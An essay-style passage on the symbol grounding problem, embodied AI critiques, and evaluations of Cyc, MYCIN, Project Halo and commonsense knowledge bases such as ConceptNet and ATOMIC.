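Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave the philosophical claim its best-known form. He describes trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each unknown character leads to more unknown characters, so the search never arrives at what anything means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though cryptologists manage something similar with ancient scripts by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and a program that contains only symbols is in much the same position.

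Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A symbol system manipulates its symbols according to their shapes alone.
2. Whatever meaning the symbols have therefore comes from the people who interpret them.
3. Defining symbols by means of other symbols cannot supply the missing meaning.
4. The meanings in people's heads do not depend on an outside interpreter.

Harnad concludes that thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols, and that a mind's symbols must rest on something that is not a symbol.

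Cyc manipulates symbols by their shapes alone, and it meets Harnad's strict definition of a symbol system because it contains explicit rules that are themselves made of symbols. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it doesn't qualify, because it contains no such rule. Cyc's English names help its staff but don't affect its reasoning. If someone replaced every name with a serial number, so that Dog became 4017 and Tail became 9233, the inference engine would derive the same conclusions, in numbers.

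The meaning may not all come from interpreters, because the relations among symbols limit what the symbols could stand for. If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, the letters could stand for a melon, a lemon and a grape, or for a bucket, a cup and a thimble, but not for a grape, a lemon and a melon. Adding that people drink from B would rule out the lemon. However, this works only for a reader who already knows what "bigger" and "drink" mean, and in a knowledge base those are symbols too. Tens of millions of assertions must rule out an enormous number of interpretations. Whether they would rule out all but the right one is disputed, and the program has nothing outside the symbols to check an interpretation against.

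The dictionary premise is the strongest of the four when applied to Cyc, and the project's founder, Douglas Lenat, came close to accepting it. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, examined a *Wall Street Journal* lead story in which a court "dismantled" Texaco's protection against a "crippling" bond and pushed the company to the "brink". They observed that such layered metaphors eventually rest on bodily ideas such as up, cold, pain, inside and sleep. In a person, those ideas connect to sensations. In Cyc they are more symbols, so adding assertions links them only to other symbols.

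The premise that people's own meanings need no interpreter rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines following a computer program's rules by hand and answering Chinese messages so well that Chinese speakers can't tell he doesn't know the language. He concludes that because he still wouldn't understand Chinese, a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. Philosophers have argued over this since 1980. Instead of trying to settle the dispute with further argument, Harnad arrives at a practical test of whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad admits that passing the test would not guarantee subjective meaning, but it turns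 a claim about meaning into a requirement that engineers could try to meet.

Harnad thought that finding the right way to connect a symbol system to the world, which its defenders offered as the solution, was almost the whole problem of explaining thought. He proposed that a person stores analogue copies of what reaches the eyes, learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. He suggested neural networks for learning the features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to perception in this way, a written definition can connect a new word. Someone who has never seen a zebra but knows that it is a horse with stripes could recognise one at first sight.

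Defining a zebra as a striped horse shows how written facts can be useful, since one sentence replaces many sightings. But the definition depends heavily on its features, and a horse in a striped blanket fits it too. It is also hard to say which visible features would identify everything that people drink from, and harder still for an abstract concept such as justice.

### Bodies and know-how

Harnad kept symbols but grounded them in the senses. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, thought a robot with good senses would hardly need symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot should therefore look again instead of consulting a stored description.

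Brooks's robot Allen had sonar and three layers of control. The bottom layer treated each sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance, and the sum of these forces set the robot's direction. The middle layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, and the top layer steered towards distant places. Nothing in Allen stood for "wall" or "person", yet it would sit in the middle of a room and scurry off when someone approached. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, chased moving objects without hitting them. They had four sensors, each with only a yes or no reading, and their whole program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

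These robots show that avoiding and following things need no knowledge base, but making tea might still need one. Brooks appeals to evolution to extend the result. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. He considers the objection that symbols may have been the invention that sped everything up, in which case AI could start with them, and replies that mobile robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own. That was relevant evidence in 1990, but the time evolution took is a poor guide to what engineers will find hard. Brooks still holds the idea, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks republished his 2011 paper "The Case for Embodied Intelligence".

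Dreyfus (1992) argues in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that the background of common sense consists largely of skills for dealing with things and people, and is not a set of statements. A beginner at chess applies rules about material and control of the centre, whereas a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. Feigenbaum had argued that people who once followed a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compares this to supposing that cyclists who learned with training wheels now ride with invisible ones.

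Dreyfus takes another example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society where people exchange gifts. A return gift has to be different from the original and come later, because giving back the same thing at once amounts to refusing it. An editor could put this rule into Cyc. But how much later, and how different, the gift should be depends on style and occasion, and people who grew up with the custom get it right without working it out. Someone who has mastered the custom can even give a new kind of gift that everyone recognises as just right, which a program without the skill could not foresee.

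The chess example is good evidence about how experts think, but it doesn't prove that nobody could put the skill into statements. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle that no cyclist uses. Dreyfus grants that there is no proof either way and bases his case on the unexpected difficulties that every attempt had met. His objection did not extend to neural networks, which he welcomed because they learn from examples without anyone supplying the rules. Much of common sense is easy to put into words, such as the fact that a person must be awake to eat. Dreyfus's objection is most convincing where the right answer is a matter of degree, such as how tightly to hold a wet cup.

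### The case for leaving out the senses

Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that stored knowledge might be useless or even harmful for perception and movement. They proposed to describe perception, emotion and motion in the knowledge base, in enough detail for the program to understand people who were seeing, feeling or moving. Cyc would not see anything, but it could contain the fact that a person in a dark room cannot read a newspaper. Facts about seeing might be enough for their aim, which was a program that could understand texts and later learn by reading them.

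Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, sets out an argument for working out concepts first and leaving their links to the world until later. Creatures with different senses and limbs need different links, but they can share the concepts. A bat finds a moth by its echo and a person finds it by sight, but both have to deal with something that flies and moves away. *Post-Embodied AI*, an essay on whether AI needs a body, attributes to Lenat the similar view that people learn everyday facts through their bodies, but someone could give a program the same facts as a long list.

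Yuret (1997), in *The practical problem*, considers another defence, that Cyc models an adult mind that has stopped developing. A child has to learn to divide a continuous spectrum into red and blue, and a room into tables and chairs. Cyc's staff have already made these divisions, so the program only has to reason with them. Yuret points out that the defence works only if the mechanisms for perceiving and forming concepts have no part in later learning and reasoning, and he thinks they do have a part. The problem is especially awkward for a program meant to learn by reading, because it will meet concepts that its designers did not supply.

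People blind from birth are the best evidence for defenders of knowledge bases such as Lenat's, since they have ample common sense without ever having seen anything. In a television programme that set Lenat's views against Dreyfus's, the reply to Dreyfus was the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, and she had learned much of what she knew from books read to her. Dreyfus answered that she was nothing like a computer, because she had feelings, a body with an inside and an outside, and long practice in talking to people, all of which she could use to imagine what the books described.

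Madeleine's case refutes the claim that common sense requires sight or skilful hands. It does not show that a list of facts would have been enough, because she could feel warmth and hunger and hear voices. Dreyfus's answer does not show that these abilities were necessary, since no one could remove them and test whether she would still have common sense. The case is therefore much better evidence against Brooks's view that a robot should get all its knowledge from its own sensors than it is for Cyc.

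Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). According to Kirsh, Smith was mainly concerned about the assumption that concepts can be worked out separately from their links to the world. Kirsh gives the example of John, who knows that a pen is on a desk. To have these concepts, John must at least be able to recombine them, and so understand what it would be for the pen to be on a chair. A knowledge base can do that. But to grasp a concept, John may also need background skills in perceiving and acting, so that he can find the pen and use it. If so, Lenat and Feigenbaum left out most of the work. A symbol called Pen in a program's memory shows that its designer has the concept, but not that the program does.

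Whether Smith is right depends partly on what the system is for. A program that answers written questions about pens may never need to find one, so linking its concepts to perception can wait. A robot needs that link earlier, because concepts finished without it may not match anything the robot's sensors can detect. Brooks predicted the same problem for symbols that engineers design without the sensors in mind.

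### From a kitchen worktop to an assertion

The engineering claim is about particular steps, which one example can illustrate. A household robot has to make tea. The worktop has a kettle, a white mug with three pencils in it and, farther back, a glass jug. A person would see at once that they could use the mug if they took out the pencils. The robot has a camera and a knowledge base whose vocabulary consists of names and the relations between them.

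Connecting a knowledge base to images begins with detecting objects. A typical detector draws a box around part of the image and attaches a label from a fixed list, with a score, such as "cup, 0.93". The knowledge base receives the label but not the pixels, so pencils in the cup or a chip in its rim are lost unless they are labelled too. If the detector misses a transparent jug, no rule about jugs will apply.

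The program then has to match the label to an entry. A knowledge base may have separate entries for "cup", "mug", "coffee mug" and "container", each with its own facts. If the program picks "container", it misses the fact that people drink from the object. If it picks a narrow entry such as "souvenir mug", it may find hardly any facts.

The program also has to choose a sense of the word. "Cup" can mean a unit of volume in a recipe or a football trophy. The image would rule out both, but the program now has only the word. A search of the early ConceptNet could return facts about every sense. In a logic like Cyc's, each sense can have its own symbol, but someone has to decide which symbol goes with the detector's label.

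Estimating size and position is a matter of geometry. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where f is a constant of the camera, measured in pixels. If f is 800, a mug 10 centimetres tall and one metre away is 80 pixels high in the image, and so is a jug 20 centimetres tall and two metres away. A single image has lost the difference. A second camera or a depth sensor can recover it, and so can a stored fact. If the program knows that mugs are about 10 centimetres tall, it can calculate that this one is a metre away, though it will be wrong about a doll's mug. The program must then turn its measurements into relations such as "near", and lose the figures. Twelve centimetres from the kettle is near for someone reaching for the mug, but perhaps not near enough to matter for someone worried about heat.

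Next the program retrieves facts about cups: people drink from them, they break, they belong in cupboards. Which of these matter depends on the task, but the detector produced its labels without reference to any task. Brooks illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in which a monkey must use a box to reach some bananas. A description of the box, the bananas and their positions suits the puzzle, but it can't be used to decide whether the bananas are rotten because it leaves out the state of their skins. Brooks concluded that the right symbolic description depends on the task, and noted that vision researchers were only beginning to design systems on that basis.

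Finally, the program has to apply what it knows about cups in general to the one in front of it. It might use a default rule:

`is-a(mug7, Cup) ∧ ¬Abnormal(mug7) ⇒ CanPourInto(mug7)`

A robot may have a rule that it can pour tea into any normal cup. If its camera shows a cup, mug7, with pencils in it, but the program has no record of anything abnormal about mug7, it will pour the tea over the pencils. The logic works as intended, and an editor may even have written down that a cup with something in it is an exception. The program fails because the pencils in the image were never recorded as a fact that the rule could use.

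Small errors also accumulate along the chain. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose each of the six steps comes out right 95% of the time when the steps before it were right. The whole chain is then right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). At 99% per step, it is right about 94% of the time. A robot can therefore have good vision and good facts and still often fail to combine them.

None of this makes the task impossible. Neural networks that learn from images and text together can choose the label, term and sense, and they name objects far more reliably than the vision programs of 1990. A robot can also look at the mug again once it knows what the mug is for, which recovers much of what the labels left out. The engineering claim is therefore too strong. The kitchen scene supports a narrower claim that if only a list of names and relations passes from the camera to the knowledge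 base, the list will often lack detail that the task turns out to need.

### Language models without senses

A language model trained only on text is roughly like Harnad's learner with no first language, who must learn Chinese from Chinese alone, though the model has an immense amount of text. Such models write fluently and can answer many everyday questions, even though people seldom write down the most obvious facts. This doesn't refute the philosophical claim, because Searle assumed perfect answers from the start and still denied that there was any understanding. It isn't a direct test either, since a neural network is not a symbol system by Harnad's definition. But Harnad also suggested that the lack of grounding might explain symbolic AI's limited success, and that now looks less likely. If a program can learn to answer everyday questions from text alone, missing senses are probably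 not the main reason coded facts carried over badly to new questions in words.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the new version of the puzzle the vector grounding problem, because a language model works on vectors, or lists of numbers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the kinds of grounding they distinguish: referential (a word's link to the thing it stands for), sensorimotor (its link to perceiving and acting), relational, communicative and epistemic. Cyc's symbols have many links to one another, which gives them a great deal of relational grounding, but they have no sensorimotor grounding. Much of the argument about whether symbols "mean anything" depends on which kind of grounding a speaker has in mind.

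*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three replies to the view that text-trained models lack meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number or a quark, and text is a good source for such relations. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with them, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model that learns from the community's writing may inherit the reference. Pavlick thinks that thought experiments cannot settle the matter, and that researchers should examine whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

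*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view and argues that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. The text was meaningful before any model processed it because its writers had handled and seen things and answered to other people for what they said about them. On this account, all the grounding comes from humans, and a model can lose some of it by making things up but can never add any. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept most of this history but would disagree that reference that comes from other speakers is any less real.

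These replies also apply to knowledge bases. If a language model can inherit reference from a community of speakers, so can Cyc, whose staff learned the word "dog" from the same community. If meaning lies in relations among concepts, Cyc contains tens of millions of assertions about such relations. Anyone who accepts either reply for language models should not call Cyc's symbols meaningless. The engineering problem remains, because a model trained only on text is no better than Cyc at finding the pencils in the mug. The philosophical question also remains open. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

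## What expert systems and Cyc did in use

Programs with hand-written rules have failed in the ways one would expect from the arguments about exceptions and rare cases. Cyc was started because of the failures of expert systems, so it is fair to ask of Cyc too how well it answers questions its writers did not foresee, and whether it gives any warning when a question is beyond it.

### MYCIN and the loan program

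MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's age, sex, symptoms and laboratory results, and accepted only single words or standard phrases as answers. When the doctor's answers fitted the pattern in one of its rules, the program carried out that rule's action, such as asking another question or recommending an antibiotic. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases.

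McCarthy describes how MYCIN, told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. No rule in MYCIN could have prevented this advice, because its vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments but had no term for illness or death. McCarthy called such programs brittle, since they usually don't recognise their own limits. The cholera advice is more dangerous than an error message because it looks like any other advice. If the user typed in a bacterium that doctors had identified only after MYCIN was finished, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program at least replied "unrecognized response".

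McCarthy's example is a demonstration, not a record of harm to a patient, and cholera was outside MYCIN's subject. It shows that MYCIN did not check whether it was competent to answer, but not how often it would have misled anyone, and McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. MYCIN never went into routine use. Some of the experts McCarthy asked thought it could if someone kept its database up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near ready because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy thought it did reasonably well without common sense as long as the user supplied some.

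Cyc's builders told a similar story about a loan-approval program that accepted an 18-year-old applicant who claimed 20 years in the same job. Presumably it had a rule that favoured long employment. Another line of code, rejecting anyone whose years of work exceed their age minus 14, would have caught this applicant, but not one who claimed to hold three full-time jobs or whose eldest child was older than the applicant. Each of these errors needs its own check, which someone has to think of in advance. Lenat proposed giving the program general facts, such as that people do nothing before they are born, from which it could derive the checks. The story is only an anecdote, though, and a lender with a dozen simple checks might have had little need for a commonsense knowledge base.

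Lenat's earlier research had also run into limits. The Automated Mathematician, Lenat's doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, then ran out of promising things to try. Its successor, Eurisko, could revise its own rules of thumb, and in 1981 it helped Lenat design a fleet that won a tournament of a space-war game, but it eventually stalled too. In WIRED's interview *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was "hitting the same brick wall", the lack of common sense.

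### A short session in 1994

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc, in a short session in 1994, near the end of the project's original ten-year plan. Pratt had prepared a list of questions, but the session barely reached them. Pratt told Stanford Magazine that neither Cyc's knowledge nor its reasoning was as good as claimed.

A later post to a mailing list, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, considers whether Cyc's growth to 1.4 million assertions, about three times as many as at Pratt's visit, would have changed the result. (Shortly before the visit, the staff had cut the base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant assertions.) The writer was sceptical, having gathered from Pratt's report that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic accounts had led Pratt to expect. That fraction is a guess based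 on another guess, since nobody had a measure of coverage. The session is good evidence that Cyc fell short of its publicity in 1994 but poor evidence about Cyc twenty years later, and a visitor who can ask only a few questions may happen to pick the wrong ones.

### The chemistry exam

Project Halo was a much better test. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, began it in 2002 and hired three teams: Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by the research institute SRI International, with members from Boeing and the University of Texas. Each team had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Vulcan then locked the three systems away on its own computers and released an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which can earn American school pupils college credit. The systems could not read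 English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out information. Three chemistry professors marked all 168 parts of the exam, giving separate marks for the answer and for the system's explanation in English.

*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004), written by the team that built SRI's system, reports the average scores of three systems. SRI's system scored 49% for its answers and 36% for its explanations, Ontoprise's scored 44% and 32%, and Cycorp's scored 37% and 24%. A score of 49% corresponds to 3 on the AP's five-point scale, which is close to the average for human candidates and enough for course credit at some good universities. Vulcan had set a hard exam to expose the technology's weaknesses, and the organisers were surprised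 by how well the systems did. The result is evidence that coded facts can help answer questions their writers have not seen.

SRI's system did best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 70%. It scored 42% on detailed problems, which were mostly calculations, and 35% on free-form questions, which asked for comparisons and explanations. Barker and colleagues traced many of the lost marks to knowledge engineers who were not chemists. One engineer had entered the false statement that only cations (positively charged ions) can be Lewis acids. The team had also assumed that any question about an ionic equation concerned chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300°C. Another question asked for the difference between the two 3s in 3HNO₃. The system stored them as different concepts but had no method for explaining how they differed.

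All three systems did very badly on a question about phenol, a very weak acid, in an extremely dilute solution. The usual shortcut for a weak acid takes the concentration of hydrogen ions to be the square root of the acid's strength Kₐ times its concentration C:

$$[\mathrm{H^+}]\approx\sqrt{K_aC}=\sqrt{1.3\times10^{-10}\times10^{-5}}\approx3.6\times10^{-8}$$

The shortcut gives a pH of about 7.4, which implies that adding an acid to water makes it alkaline, since anything above 7 is alkaline. The question asked whether the result was acceptable and, if not, what might have gone wrong. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, and adding the constant for water, 10⁻¹⁴, under the square root gives a pH just below 7. A student can answer by noticing that the result is absurd. The organisers suspected that the systems failed because they could not represent and reason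 about their own methods. MYCIN's treatment for cholera has much the same fault, since the program did not check its answer against its purpose.

Ontoprise's work before the exam gives a rough measure of how far its encoded knowledge was fitted to known questions. The team first encoded the textbook without looking at the 50 sample questions Vulcan had supplied, and the system could then handle about 30% of them. After the team revised the knowledge base, it could handle about 70%. It scored 44% on the new questions in the exam. Some of this drop is because the exam was designed to be harder, but the rise from 30% to 70% came from fitting the knowledge to particular questions.

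Cycorp entered a knowledge base about a hundred times larger than the others'. It included 6,000 concepts from OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, and 8,000 from the full version, and the team added only 1,000 new ones. The organisers expected the extra knowledge to help with the free-form questions, some of which required a little common sense, but SRI's system did clearly better on them. Cycorp could not show that the extra knowledge had helped. SRI's team also gained little from general knowledge, and estimated that 10–20% of its knowledge base came from a library it had built earlier.

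Cycorp lost marks for other reasons too. If its system could not prove one multiple-choice answer, it tried to rule out the others, and when several remained it gave them all and got no credit. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and the graders complained that the chemistry was buried in them, though they seldom found a mistake. SRI had four chemists on its team and Cycorp had none. Halo is reasonable evidence that breadth did not help in a specialist subject, where Cyc's founders had hoped it would rescue expert systems. It is weak evidence about everyday reasoning, because textbook chemistry needs far less common sense than reading a newspaper. The project also confirmed that the method was expensive, since coding the material cost each team about $10,000 per page.

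### Outside users and paying customers

Cycorp also licensed ResearchCyc, a version with about 500,000 concepts and five million facts, to researchers outside the company. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran used it to improve web searches by adding related terms to a query and excluding other senses of its words. In *Improving Web-Query Processing Through Semantic Knowledge* (2008), they call this use successful but their results preliminary. They had to read the program's source code to find a function that returned the possible meanings of a word. Part of the software would not run under Windows XP or Debian Linux. ResearchCyc also had no concept for *mate*, a South American tea, so it could not help with the query "drink mate Barcelona". They concluded that it worked best alongside other resources such as WordNet, a free database of English words and their senses.

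The query "Clinton hobbies" went wrong for a different reason. ResearchCyc contained Bill, Hillary and Chelsea Clinton. When the user picked Bill, the search program treated the other two as unwanted senses of the word and excluded pages that named them, though a page about a man's hobbies may well mention his wife and daughter. All three entries were correct. The error came from the search program's rule and from the lack of anything in ResearchCyc to show how closely the three were related. In a 2010 paper on ResearchCyc's usability, the same three researchers reported the deeply nested microtheories that Davis and Marcus later cited. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) asks whether this nesting is a feature, an unavoidable result of the design or simply carelessness, and no outsider could tell.

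Davis and Marcus found in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Davis explains why one would be difficult. Testers can judge a translation program by its translations, but Cyc has no particular task to test it on. People wrote its assertions by hand, so nearly all are presumably true, and the important question is how much is missing. Nobody can measure that without some idea of everything common sense includes. Cyc was also so hard for newcomers to use that any evaluation would need its staff's help.

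Davis asked Cycorp to publish an overview of what Cyc contained, a full account of at least one well-covered subject, and many worked examples with variants. The variants matter because Cyc must avoid being misled by wrong rules as well as have the right ones. Davis thought there were astonishingly few published examples. Most of them only combined the classification of things with limits on what can fill a role, such as the rule that whatever eats must be alive. Davis suggested demonstrations such as having Cyc reject impossible readings of a text, including some that Google Translate produces.

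According to Davis, most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", an opinion common even among specialists in knowledge representation. When they needed facts about the world, they turned to Wikipedia, WordNet or ConceptNet. Few of them had used Cyc, so their opinion is weak evidence about its contents, but their choice of other resources shows that it was difficult to obtain and use. Cyc is the only project of its kind on this scale, so nobody can tell whether its faults came from writing common sense in logic or from the company that built it, which published little.

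Davis notes that Cycorp's customers were evidently satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years. Military and intelligence agencies probably supplied about half of the money before 2010, and commercial work has paid for everything since 2016. A magazine profile, *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), reports that Goldman Sachs used Cyc for internal monitoring, and cites a document leaked by Edward Snowden on its use by the U.S. National Security Agency. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project at the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to return suitable patients and the reasoning behind each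 choice.

Cyc's general knowledge was not enough for this project, so Cycorp had to add medical knowledge and a new interface. No figures are public for how many patients the system found or missed. Cyc's known commercial uses, such as searching records and combining databases, are in areas where large software companies also sell products, and no published comparison shows that its common sense gave customers an advantage. A contract renewal is evidence that the service was useful, but its usefulness might depend as much on Cycorp's skilled staff as on Cyc's millions of general assertions.

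### Lenat's forecasts

Lenat expected Cyc to need hand-written rules from its staff only until it had enough of them to learn by reading and, eventually, by running its own experiments. The 1985 plan allowed ten years for the project. In the WIRED interview of April 1994, Lenat's forecast was 1997, and the estimate of how many rules Cyc would need had risen. Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was close to being able to support language understanding and machine learning. In 2016, when Cyc had 15 million rules, Lenat told WIRED that it was ready for the real world. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still credits Cyc's tens of millions of rules to the painstaking work of logicians, linguists and other specialists. This is much the same method as in 1984, and the document does not describe Cyc taking over the work by reading.

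Yuxi Liu's long archival history of Cyc, written in 2025, concludes that the project failed. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, reproduces Liu's summary, which puts the total cost at $200 million. That is well above the total of $120 million recorded for 2017, but it is plausible, since a staff of fifty costing $200,000 each per year would add $60 million in six years. Liu is also right that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that did not come. It is fair to say that Cyc failed in its original aim of building a program that learns for itself.

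Lenat's missed dates show that he could not predict how much knowledge would be enough. Each extension makes it more plausible that no amount would be enough, but does not prove it. The 1985 plan's measure, the number of new commonsense frames per article, might have settled the question, and thirty years of published figures for it would be more useful than any of the forecasts.

### The case for Cyc

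In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes a defence of Cyc by Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University. Forbus accepts that industry now has knowledge bases with billions of facts, but holds that Cyc is still the most expressive, "capturing more of the range of thoughts that humans are capable of". For example, Cyc's logic can represent what one person believes about another's intentions, which a triple cannot do. Forbus's group has also used Cyc's vocabulary for decades. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, explains that a Northwestern knowledge base incorporating it supports CogSketch, a program that interprets sketches, and a tool for reasoning by analogy. This is good evidence that other people can build on Cyc's concepts. It does not show whether Cyc's rules give reliable answers to unforeseen questions, because Forbus's group mainly reuses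 the vocabulary.

Others defend the goal more than the method. Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes software for mathematics and for answering factual questions, wholeheartedly agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he recalls that Lenat at first thought the main problem was searching for the correct inferences among the statements. This emphasis on search fits McDermott's complaint that a store of axioms is of little use without the program that will reason with it.

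Lenat and Marcus made the fullest case for Cyc in 2023. They list sixteen abilities that an AI system should have before people trust it, beginning with explaining its answers. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and cannot reliably show where an answer came from. Cyc can list every rule and fact behind a conclusion, so a person who doubts the conclusion can look for the wrong step and correct it. Lenat and Marcus propose that Cyc check a language model's output and reject what contradicts common sense, while the model drafts new assertions for Cyc, which people or Cyc itself would then review. They argue from examples and report no test scores, so their paper is better evidence that Cyc's reasoning can be inspected than that it is reliable.

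Project Halo gives some independent support for the quality of Cyc's reasoning, since the graders rarely found an error in its long-winded explanations. But an explanation can show only the rules that the program used. MYCIN could also explain its reasoning to a doctor, and every step behind the two weeks of tetracycline may have been correct. The doctor could see what was wrong with the advice only by knowing that a patient with cholera needs fluids at once, which was not in the explanation.

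## How much the knowledge bases cover, and how well models extend them

Davis's objection to evaluating Cyc, that nobody has a list of everything it ought to contain, applies to every commonsense knowledge base. Xie and Pu (2021), in *How Commonsense Knowledge Helps with Natural Language Tasks*, found no standard way to judge the quality of these bases, so researchers have relied on indirect measurements. They sort a base's statements by kind, ask people to check a sample, or count how many also appear in another base. They also train a model on some of the statements and test it on others, which comes closest to directly testing whether coded facts generalise.

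### What the statements are about

ConceptNet 5.7 has 3.4 million English triples. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) report in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* that 90% of them are taxonomic, such as a mango being a fruit, or lexical, such as two words being synonyms. That leaves roughly 340,000 about what things are for, where they are found or what causes what. When the team built ATOMIC 2020, the enlarged successor to ATOMIC, they kept only 172,000 of the 3.4 million. They dropped most of the rest because a language model could easily supply it or because it was unreliable.

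Shen and Kejriwal (2020), in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, sampled 4 million triples at random from ConceptNet in all its languages. More than a million used the generic link RelatedTo, while 2,146 used CapableOf, 869 used ObstructedBy and 13 used LocatedNear. Practical relations like these last three probably make up a larger share of the English triples, but a robot that needs to know what might obstruct it would find little in either the English or the full set.

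The facts are also spread thinly across entities. ConceptNet has 0.833 distinct entities per triple. Each triple links two entities, so the average entity appears in about 2.4 triples, compared with about 36 in a standard test set from Freebase, an encyclopaedic knowledge graph. Malaviya, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context*, attribute this sparseness to the entries being written as free-form text. "Eat breakfast" and "have breakfast", for example, can be separate entries, each with its own few links.

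Less is known about Cyc. The last public version, OpenCyc 4.0, had 239,000 concepts and 2,039,000 facts, which Davis and Marcus describe as mostly taxonomic. They could not tell what fraction of the full Cyc deals with common sense and what fraction with special applications such as medical records. Hwang and colleagues left Cyc out of their comparison because its research licence had ended and a commercial one cost over $1 million. OpenCyc may be a poor guide to the full Cyc, whose main attraction is its rules. A program needs taxonomy to apply a rule about soft solids to a carrot, but without such rules it can infer little from knowing that a carrot is a soft solid.

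Programs that read the web produce a different imbalance. On 9 June 2015 NELL had 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem". It assigned 90.3% confidence to the claim that "illustrations of swollen lymph nodes" was a lymph node. Davis and Marcus also asked another web-mining system what is made of wood. Its top twenty answers included "furniture" and "chair", but also "this one" and "all". A crowdsourced base gave mostly sensible answers to the same question, such as "table" and "pencil".

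### Accuracy and overlap

Hwang and colleagues took 3,000 random triples from each of four knowledge graphs and had three crowdworkers rate each triple. They counted a triple as acceptable if most of its raters thought it at least sometimes true or likely. The raters accepted 91.3% of ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% of the original ATOMIC and 88.6% of ConceptNet's commonsense portion. They accepted only 41.7% of TransOMCS, a set of 18.48 million triples extracted automatically from web sentences. TransOMCS may therefore contain some 7.7 million acceptable triples, far more than the others, but a program looking up a fact has no way to identify them.

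"Sometimes true" is a low bar. Razniewski (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Construction in the Age of Big Data*, gives the example "lions attack humans" and asks whether this applies to most lions, in most places, most of the time. A rater could reasonably accept it, but a program that used it as a default rule would often be wrong. Hwang and colleagues had also asked workers for creative uses of objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, and raters in the audit dismissed some of these as far-fetched. Raters accepted 82.3% of the object uses in ATOMIC 2020, against 96.3% in ConceptNet. Yet unusual uses are among the facts most likely to help in an unforeseen situation.

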